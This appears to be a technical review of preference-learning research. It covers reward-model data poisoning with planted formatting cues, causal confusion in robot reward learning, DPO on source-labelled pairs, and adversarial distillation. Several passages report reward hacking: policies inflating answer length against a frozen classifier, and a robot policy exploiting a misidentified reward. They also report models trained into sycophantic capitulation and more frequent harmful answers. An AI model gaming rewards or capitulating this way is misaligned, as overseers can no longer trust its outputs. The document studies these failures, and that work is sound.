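Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a formatting cue in a reward model's training data. They took about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those that contained the format, and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They then tested the reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format. A reward model with no format preference would pick each version half the time.

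| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Picks the version with bold text | Picks the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The first increase for bold text amounts to only seven test pairs and could be due to chance, but the increase to 88% amounts to 61 pairs. At 0.7%, there were at most about 500 planted pairs. These may have been enough because the removal left no other pairs in the data that contradicted them. A phrase that only one of two sources uses would have the same advantage in source-labeled data, however rare it was.

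Zhang and colleagues next trained policies on a reward model whose training data contained both cues, with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The policies started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. In the three-round version of DPO, the policy wrote new answers for each round and the reward model ranked them.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (programming) |
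|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

The scores on MATH and HumanEval barely moved while the formatting changed a great deal, much as the theory predicts for a style-only reward. But three rounds of DPO improved the GSM8K score by 3.6 points, which doesn't fit that prediction. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, also rose from 10% to 33%, and some of that rise may come from formatting. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers that differed only in bold text, it favored the bold version in 80% of the pairs and the plain version in 1%, and the rest were ties.

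The planted pairs may not have caused all of the new formatting either. A public model trained from the same starting point with the same code used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, although its reward model had learned from a larger dataset with nothing planted in it. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that trained the same policy with four reward models. The policy came to use more bold text and lists with all four, even the one without planted pairs, but the increase was larger when the reward model had learned the planted preference.

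### Causal confusion in robots

Researchers described this problem in simulated robots before it became a common concern about chatbots. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that correlates with the right outcome in the training data but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. The paper illustrates causal confusion in a policy with a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

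In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements. They labeled the comparisons with a known true reward, so they could compare a policy trained on a learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
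|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policy that did worse. The training method therefore worked, and the fault lay in the reward. In the feeding task's training data, for example, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance, which is zero at the mouth and negative behind it. The policy got a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

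This cue was an unintended result of how the researchers generated the movements, just as a source cue results from using two models to write the answers. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that had no effect on the true reward, the reaching policy improved drastically. A developer can't easily do the same with text, because the words that reveal the source also convey the content.

### From planted cues to real ones

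Planted cues probably overstate how completely a real source cue would take over a policy. Planted cues such as an option's position or a bold heading are easy to detect, and in most of these experiments the cue predicted the label perfectly. A real source cue is spread across wording, layout, length and tone. It is also partly tied to substance, since the strong source tends to be right more often. In the running example, the ideal score also rewards correct answers, whereas the pairs with three and two headings reward only headings. Planted cues are therefore poor evidence of how much correctness a policy would learn along with the style.

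Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested how reliable a cue has to be. They placed the tag "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option in multiple-choice questions and trained models to give the correct letter, mostly by imitation rather than with a reward. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of common-sense questions. Without any tags, the models were still right 72% to 78% of the time. A tag with the made-up word "Florp" worked as well as one with "Reward".

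Jia and Wu then made the tag mark a wrong option in some of the training questions. On mathematics problems, reliance on the tag rose steeply once it was right about 90% of the time. On science questions, the models followed a misplaced tag 5% of the time if it had been right in half of the training questions, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. A single source cue is often less than 90% reliable. Length, for example, was 82% reliable in Curci and colleagues' Qwen pairs. However, Sun and colleagues' classifier, which read whole answers, was right 97% of the time, so a reward model could combine many weak cues into a very reliable one. The 90% threshold might also differ for pairs, because Jia and Wu's models chose among more than two options.

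In their DPO test, a misplaced tag gave the wrong letter the highest score on 81% of questions at $\beta = 0.05$ and on 62% at $\beta = 0.1$. The larger effect at the lower $\beta$ fits the theory, but the test measured only the model's first choice of letter, not its finished answers.

Two studies planted a fixed opening phrase, a cue closer to an author's signature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes adding "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, so that choosing the answer with the phrase would be right 80% of the time. The policy learned the phrase by imitating preferred answers before the reward was used, so the reward's own effect is harder to isolate. In *RRM* (2024), the phrase was "Sure, here is the response:", and only 10% of the preferred answers had it. The researchers then added the phrase at random to new answers and had reward models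 choose the best one. The phrase misled an ordinary reward model more than one trained to ignore such artifacts.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO can come to rely on a cue. The cue may predict the winner directly, or it may be correlated with features that matter, so that training gives it some of the weight those features should get. A source cue can do both, and adding more pairs from the same two sources prevents neither. The paper's remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue, with the winner chosen at random. In one experiment, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer in the test. The model preferred the safe answer 59.3% of the time with 500 ties picked at random, and 68.4% of the time with 500 ties on which it had shown the strongest preference. Removing everything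 that makes an answer sound like GPT-4 is much harder than deleting emojis, which a program can do without changing the answer's meaning.

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) studies a diffuse authorship cue that nobody planted. In a public set of multiple-choice questions, the correct option is a passage from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier given only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, barely separated the two (AUROC 56%). Xin trained one policy on the original questions and another on versions with every option reworded, then put one original wrong option back into reworded test questions. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the first policy and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original text did not seem to teach the policy a shortcut.

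This is the most realistic cue in any of these experiments, but the test was weak. Each policy was trained only once, for 60 steps, and even on the original questions they were right only 28% and 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The option meant to attract them was also model-written, so a learned preference for human prose would have done little to make a policy choose it.

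## Training experiments in which the stronger model's answer is always preferred

Several groups have trained policies on real source labels rather than planted cues, mostly with DPO. Two studies from 2025 report the best and worst results. Geng and colleagues matched the performance of a leading open training recipe without using a judge to label the answers. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on source labels gave harmful answers more than three times as often as models trained on their own answers that a reward model had ranked.

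### Two weak models improve a stronger one

According to Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, a policy can learn from the difference in quality (the delta) between two answers even if it already writes answers as good as either. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training. They kept about 265,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and replaced the answers with pairs from two small models in one family, always labeling the larger model's answer as preferred. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

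| Preference data | Strong source's own average | Policy's average | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

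The original data included answers from models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the preferred answers in that data 4.44 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.98 for answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

About a third of the best policy's gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, whose judge may favor a certain style. Without that benchmark, the Qwen 3B pairs and the original data both raise the average by about 4.3 points. MATH and GSM8K count only the final answer, so better formatting could not have raised those scores. The policy also overtook its strong source on GSM8K by 5.7 points, so it did more than copy that model. Calling the Qwen 3B model "weak" is misleading for MATH, though, because it scored twice as high there as the policy did before training.

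Part of the useful difference may still have been stylistic. Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the 3B model worked through a problem and the 1.5B model gave only an answer. A policy that learns to write out its steps can solve more problems without learning any new mathematics. However, the rejected answers were slightly longer on average (777 tokens against 709), perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

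In a pilot experiment, Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Reversed labels and 21 pairs of models

Geng and colleagues tested whether DPO's effect depends on which answer is preferred. They had Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model on the pairs. Training it to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered the score to 63.2. Which answer is preferred therefore matters, although both effects are small. Reversing the labels also reverses every difference in style, so this control can't show whether the gain came from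 quality or style.

In a second check, GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs of answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. A policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for one trained on the size labels, which always prefer the 3B answer. Judging each pair therefore did not improve the average. But GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size labels, so the source model still predicted most of GPT-4o's labels, and both policies could have relied on the same cues.

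Geng and colleagues also trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o's scores to measure the quality gap in each dataset. The policy's benchmark average rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, which helps explain how data with much weaker answers could match it.

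Training on two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72B model's answers were labeled as preferred, over the 32B model's in one and the 14B model's in the other. During training, the policy became less likely to write either the preferred or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does particular harm when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behavior even if the labels are correct.

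### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each question is a random point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the right answer is 0 or 1, depending on which side of a flat boundary $x$ lies. A model is a direction in this space. Its error rate is the angle between its direction and the true one, $\theta^*$, divided by 180 degrees.

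A strong teacher $\theta_c$ and a weak teacher $\theta_r$ answer each question with $y_c$ and $y_r$. Training makes the student more likely to give the strong teacher's answer and less likely to give the weak teacher's. The update from one question is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, which is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, the updates point along

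$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

This vector has one part along the true direction and one part at right angles to it. The part along the true direction has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of a model's angle to the truth. It is positive whenever the strong teacher is the more accurate one, however poor both may be. The other part is the difference between the teachers' errors, so any error they share cancels out. What remains does harm at the start of training only if it points the same way as the student's own error. The student therefore begins to improve if

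$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and each $e$ is the part of a model's unit-length direction that is perpendicular to the truth. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the right-hand side is close to zero. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the condition holds for at least 90% of random teacher pairs once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

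But the improvement can be tiny. In this example, if all three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, the student is right 80.2% of the time when training stops at the best moment, and 57% of the time if training continues forever. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction but are still perpendicular to the student's, most of the error cancels and the student can reach 87%. Sibling models probably share many mistakes, so they may make better pairs than unrelated models with the same gap in accuracy.

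Each answer in this proof is a single digit, so it has no tone or layout. A stylistic habit that distinguishes two real language models would recur across the whole dataset and add a component to $v$ unrelated to the truth. The theorem shows that two poor teachers can point a student in the right direction, but not how a policy divides its learning between substance and style.

### Stronger answers and worse safety

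Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 pairs built in several ways. When they labeled pairs by source, the preferred answer came from GPT-4o or a larger open model, and the rejected answer always came from the model being trained. In other versions, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from those of 11 models or from several attempts by the model being trained.

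In the safety test, each trained model responded to 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the responses. The table gives the share that received the worst rating.

| Policy | GPT-4o preferred over policy | Larger open model preferred over policy | Reward model ranks 11 models' answers | Reward model ranks policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
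| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 29% |

Each rate is based on 100 requests, so its margin of error is at most 10 percentage points. The gap between source labels and self-ranked answers is much larger than that for all six models. Training on prompts from a second safety dataset gave a similar pattern.

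To test general ability, Wang and colleagues trained separate policies on 10,000 general prompts. For each model, average scores over five benchmarks differed by no more than about two points between the methods of building pairs. The benchmarks may be insensitive to this kind of training. Larger differences on individual benchmarks also offset each other in the averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) when GPT-4o's answers were preferred, compared with 43% and 39% when it learned from its own ranked answers.

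Wang and colleagues attribute the safety failure to a shortcut. On the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, meaning the policy's implicit reward already ranked almost every pair correctly by a wide margin. The loss fell slowly on pairs of the policy's own answers. They also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Its scores clustered near one and zero with hardly any overlap for the GPT-4o pairs, but overlapped much more for the policy's own answers. Across the datasets, the safest policies came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate.

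These results show that the policy could have used a shortcut, but a real difference in safety would also make the pairs easy to separate. If GPT-4o had refused every harmful request and the policy had answered every one, a linear classifier would have separated their responses equally well, and a rapid fall in the loss would have been a good sign.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the cue by training on preferred answers from the original safety dataset instead of GPT-4o's, again paired with the policy's own. The harmful-answer rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. All three differences from 51% are within the margin of error. None of these features seems to explain the failure alone, but a policy could still have relied on wording,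 as Sun and colleagues' classifier could, or on several cues together.

### Other explanations for the safety results

The comparison between GPT-4o's answers and the policy's own ranked answers changes both the labels and the writing. One dataset uses source labels and GPT-4o's writing, while the other uses a reward model's labels and no outside writing. The pool of 11 models helps separate these changes. Averaged over the six policies, the harmful-answer rate was 54% with GPT-4o preferred by default, 22% when the reward model chose from the pool, and 14% when it chose among the policy's own answers. About four-fifths of the 40-point gap therefore lies between source labels and reward-model labels, although the pool also changed the answers. The labels seem to have mattered more than mixing models, the danger that Wang and colleagues stress.

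In a cleaner test, the reward model would choose between GPT-4o's answer and the policy's answer to each prompt. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

Another possibility is that the preferred answers were too unlike the policy's own for it to learn from them. Two of the other datasets used the same preferred answers, taken from the original safety data. When the rejected answers also came from that data, chosen by human annotators, the average harmful-answer rate was 25.7%. When the rejected answers were the policy's own, it was 56.5%. How much the preferred answers differed from the policy's own therefore can't be the whole explanation.

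The answers in each pair may also have differed little in safety. Nobody checked whether the policy's answer was less safe than the preferred one. The policies had already learned from safety data, so some of their answers were presumably refusals, which the source labels would have marked as rejected. DPO would then have made refusing less likely, even if the policies had learned no style shortcut. Counting how often the preferred answer was the safer one would test this.

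The table of safety results also has no rates for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether source labels made the policies less safe or merely failed to make them safer. The shortcut explanation fits the rapid fall in the loss, but mistaken or uninformative labels would explain the harmful answers about as well as a shortcut would.

### Later attempts to reproduce the gains

Curci and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce the benefits of size labels. They regenerated the answers in OLMo 2 1B's preference data, using several pairs of models from the same family, and trained for 1,000 steps. The original judge-labeled data raised the 1B model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the regenerated datasets, each built from one pair, lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other policies also did worse when trained on pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B than on the original data.

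The result is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' own test on OLMo-2-7B, where preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the judge-labeled data did. The two studies used policies of different sizes, different pairs of models and different benchmarks, any of which might explain the disagreement.

Curci and colleagues blame systematic differences in style between the two sources. They show that such differences may not show up in a dataset's overall statistics. If the larger model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in programming, headings may not predict the label across all prompts even though they predict it within each subject. A policy can distinguish the subjects and learn a different cue for each.

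The experiments did not include retraining with the style differences removed, so the evidence linking those differences to the poor results is indirect. Another experiment tested whether more variety helps, using answers from nine models sorted into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferring the higher-tier model's answer. Compared with the average result from a single pair of models, this raised the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. A third policy improved slightly and a fourth did not. No judge was involved, so the improvement fits the idea that varied sources make each cue less predictive. The gains were still well below those from the judge-labeled data.

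The evidence is more favorable for models that write out long reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on answers to mathematics problems. Preferring a 7-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, without checking any of them, worked about as well as preferring correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 over incorrect ones. When they kept the 3B model for the rejected answers and used better models for the preferred ones, mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores in science and programming rose steadily.

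Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes the gains harder to interpret. One model wrote all the answers, which they paired in every combination of right and wrong. The policy averaged about 71.1% in mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after, depending on the combination. It improved even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Preferring right over wrong did best, but beat the worst combination by only 1.1 points. A rise in scores after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned which answers were correct. Measuring how much the labels contributed requires a control with reversed labels, like Geng and colleagues' test on Llama.

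### Size-based labels in OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used preference pairs labeled by model size to train both the reasoning and the chat versions of OLMo 3. For the reasoning version, further training to imitate Qwen 3 32B made the model worse. Training the 7B model to prefer Qwen 3 32B's answers over Qwen 3 0.6B's raised its average on ten tests from 70.1 to 72.7. According to *Olmo 3*, the trained model also solved more competition problems when allowed up to 32 attempts at each. This suggests that training did more than make it reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The paper cites SmolLM3, another open model, as a precedent for pairing models of different reasoning ability.

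For the chat version, the developers combined 125,000 pairs labeled by model size with 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. Each kind of data helped on different tests, and the combination beat either alone. When the developers first updated their judge and their pool of models, the judged pairs gave no better results than older data, probably because almost all the answers were now good and the pairs offered too little contrast. Adding weak models to the pool and using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4.

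Both kinds of data favored longer answers. The preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-labeled pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. They also limited training, because scores on a chat benchmark and on logic puzzles stopped improving or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

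These precautions did not prevent a less visible side effect, sycophantic agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly, and 11 objections, such as telling the model that an expert disagrees.

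| Training of OLMo 3 7B | Gives up a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12% |
| Full preference data | 32% |
| Size-labeled pairs only | 35% |
| Size-labeled pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |

Qwen 3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, so always preferring its answers favored a far more compliant model. Blank and colleagues trained policies on 15 pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. The log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. Larger models in the study were often more compliant, so the ratio might partly reflect a gap in ability. Still, density ratio theory predicts this pattern, because source labels reward whatever the stronger model does more often, including its faults.

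The training data contained almost no examples of the fault. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answers expressed agreement no more often than the rejected ones. A developer reading the pairs would have been unlikely to predict the fault. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not fix it.

Preference pairs gave better results when a judge labeled them and the answers came from a varied pool of models. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs caused less than half the increase seen with the full data. The official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on judged pairs, became slightly less likely to give in. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but replaced the preference pairs with ones labeled by model size, the rate of giving in more than doubled.

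### Why the results may differ

No experiment has tested the differences between Geng et al.'s and Wang et al.'s setups one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

Geng and colleagues paired models from the same family. Such models probably share many mistakes, which cancel in the theorem, and their writing is often harder to tell apart, as Sun and colleagues found for Qwen 2.5. A policy trained on these pairs may therefore have to learn more from the substance of the answers. But pairing within a family doesn't guarantee better results. Wang and colleagues also took preferred answers from larger models in the policy's own family, and training on these worked no better than training on GPT-4o's. Those larger models had gone through their developers' chat training, while the small ones had only Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning, so the large and small models may not have written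 much alike. The models in Curci and colleagues' pairs were more closely related, but most of the policies trained on those pairs still gained little.

In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, other models wrote both answers. Wang and colleagues instead always rejected the policy's own answer, even when it was good, which risked training away its existing refusals. In theory, an ideal reward would have moved their policies toward GPT-4o's behavior and beyond it, so the policies should have become safer if GPT-4o refused harmful requests more often than they did. Their high rates of harmful answers suggest that the labels carried little information about refusals or that the policies learned only the easier part of the difference between their answers and GPT-4o's.

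Whether preferring the stronger model's answer helps probably depends most on the behavior being tested. A larger model in the same family is usually better at mathematics, so size labels tend to favor the better answer there, but they may not for safety. Geng and colleagues tested how well their models resist prompts designed to get around refusals, and training on the best size-labeled data lowered the policy's average from 90.1 to 74.7. The strong source in that dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B, was less resistant than the weak source, the 1.5B model, at 57.6 against 71.1. Training to prefer the 3B model's answers thus made the policy less resistant too, while its general scores rose by six points.

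The Llama pairs complicate this explanation because the policy's score still fell, to 82.0, even though the larger model was the more resistant one. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which has much stronger source models and uses GPT-4o's judgments, lowered the score to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, caused the drops. The policy still refused about 96% of plainly harmful requests throughout, so the damage was narrower than in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

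## Experiments that use a source classifier as the reward

After preference training, researchers have to work out whether a policy learned from source cues or from answer quality. Several groups have avoided this problem by using a source classifier as the reward. The classifier learns to tell the strong source's answers from the policy's, and the policy gets a higher reward for answers that look like the strong source's. In the basic version, no one grades the answers for quality, so the policy can become more correct only if correctness helps the classifier recognize the source.

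### Generative adversarial distillation

The method descends from adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016 for control tasks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as a game between a policy and a discriminator, this literature's term for a source classifier. The classifier is trained to separate an expert's behavior from the policy's, while the policy is trained to make the two indistinguishable. This is useful when experts can demonstrate good behavior but nobody can write down a reward for it.

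Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) applied the idea to chatbots in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, calling their method generative adversarial distillation. They wanted to learn from a proprietary model whose developer releases its text but not its token probabilities. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations, and trained five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

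1. In a warm-up, the policy learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers directly. The classifier starts as a copy of the policy with an extra output for the score. It learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the policy's, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. The policy writes eight new answers to each prompt, and the classifier scores them.
3. Reinforcement learning compares each score with the average of the eight. It makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely, with a small KL penalty.
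4. The classifier trains on eight new pairs, in which GPT-5-Chat's answer is always the preferred one and one of the policy's answers is the rejected one. The process then returns to step 2.

The pairs in step 4 have source labels, like the datasets in the previous experiments. The main difference from ordinary RLHF is that the reward model keeps learning while the policy trains.

### Frozen and retrained classifiers

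Ye and colleagues also trained a policy against a frozen classifier to find out whether step 4 matters. They first trained the policy by imitation, then trained a classifier on that policy's answers for two passes through the data and used the classifier as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the policy began to exploit the reward. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. With a retrained classifier, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

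The frozen classifier may have exaggerated a tiny difference in length. Policies that had only imitated GPT-5-Chat wrote about 320 tokens on average, roughly ten fewer than GPT-5-Chat itself. Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect when training on pairs in which one response had three bold headings and the other had two led a policy to write 81 headings.

A second comparison makes the cause easier to see because its classifier used only eight named features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) had GPT-5.1 write answers for adults and for children, then trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce similar answers. The features were an answer's length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple logistic classifier combined these features, so the researchers could see how much weight each one had.

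Length had a positive weight. When the policy was trained against the frozen classifier, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although GPT-5.1's answers averaged only 532. By the end, a random GPT-5.1 answer outscored a random policy answer only 7.6% of the time, so the classifier usually rated the policy's answers as more like GPT-5.1's than GPT-5.1's own. When Wiliński and colleagues retrained the classifier during the run, the policy's answers stayed near 648 tokens, and GPT-5.1's answers outscored them about 54% of the time, close to chance.

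Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each policy's answers with those of the original Qwen model. Imitation alone gave a win rate of 79.0%, excluding ties. Further training against the frozen classifier reduced it to 58.1%, while training against the retrained one raised it to 85.8%. When the researchers removed length from the features and repeated both runs, the win rate was 83.7% with the frozen classifier and 84.6% with the retrained one, a difference well within the margin of error. Removing the feature that the policy exploited worked nearly as well as retraining. However, developers can't remove a feature so easily from a classifier that reads the whole text.

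Two of the features were quality scores, so this experiment does not test source recognition alone. It also includes a small test of within-source accuracy. Classifiers of this kind separated GPT-5.1's answers from those of an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 83% for adults and 91% for children. When they picked the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, their choice beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. The 16 answers were often similar, which may partly explain the low figure.

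### Scores and human judgments

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each test question and then grade it alongside the model's answer. A score of 50 means the two received equal grades. The table shows results for the largest policy, Qwen2.5-14B, on held-out prompts from the training collection and on Vicuna, a separate set of 80 questions.

| Model | Held-out prompts | Vicuna | Average length, held-out prompts |
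|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 49.9 | 329 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 322 tokens |
| After imitation only | 50.6 | 49.7 | 319 tokens |
| After adversarial distillation | 52.1 | 51.6 | 439 tokens |

The trained policy scored 52.1, slightly higher than the 51.7 of GPT-5-Chat, the model it learned from. If GPT-4o's own answer received 8 out of 10, these scores would correspond to about 8.7 and 8.6. They don't show that the two models are equally capable. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5-Chat on the Vicuna questions before any training, so this test can hardly distinguish a small open model from a leading one.

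The researchers also used GPT-4o to choose which policies to report. They saved a copy of each policy every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. This selection favors copies that match GPT-4o's preferences. The chosen policy still wrote answers a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's, and a judge may reward the extra length.

Human judges provide better evidence that the policies improved. They compared three of the trained policies with the same models before training and after imitation only. In almost all comparisons, the adversarially trained policy won more than half the time and lost less than 30%. The judges did not compare the policies with GPT-5-Chat, so the claim that they match the strong source depends on GPT-4o alone. The judges may also have preferred a clearer layout or a friendlier tone, and the evaluation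 included no questions with an answer key.

### The running example with a retrained classifier

In the running example, the ideal score initially gives 4.39 points for style S and 1.79 for a correct answer. Suppose the policy learns the style first. It now uses S in 90% of its answers, as the strong source does, but is still right only 40% of the time. A frozen classifier still gives 4.39 points for S, while a classifier retrained on the policy's new answers gives the scores below.

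| Answer | Strong source | Policy now | Ratio | New ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in style S | 72% | 36% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, in style S | 18% | 54% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Correct, without S | 8% | 4% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, without S | 2% | 6% | 0.33 | −1.10 |

Style no longer affects the score, leaving only the 1.79-point gap for correctness. If the policy overshoots and uses S in 99% of its answers, an answer in style S scores 2.40 points less than an equally correct one without it. Retraining the classifier therefore corrects overuse of S, which a frozen classifier can't do.

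The same argument shows where training ends up. With a frozen classifier, the optimum raises the density ratio between the two sources to the power $1/\beta$, which can take the policy far past the strong source. With retraining, the denominator of the ratio is the policy itself. If training settles down, the policy must be the best response to a reward computed from its own answers:

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{T}{\pi}\right)^{1/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi \;\propto\; T^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

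The weight on the strong source, $1/(1+\beta)$, is always below one, so a smaller $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the strong source but never past it.

| $\beta$ | Style S, frozen | Style S, retrained | Correct, frozen | Correct, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 68% | 96% | 69% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 86% | nearly 100% | 77% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 90% | nearly 100% | 80% |

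An ideal frozen classifier would lead to more correct answers than a retrained one, because it would also extrapolate the strong source's advantage in correctness. But it would have to accurately score answers unlike any it had seen, and real classifiers do this poorly, as the policies that wrote 1,300 tokens show.

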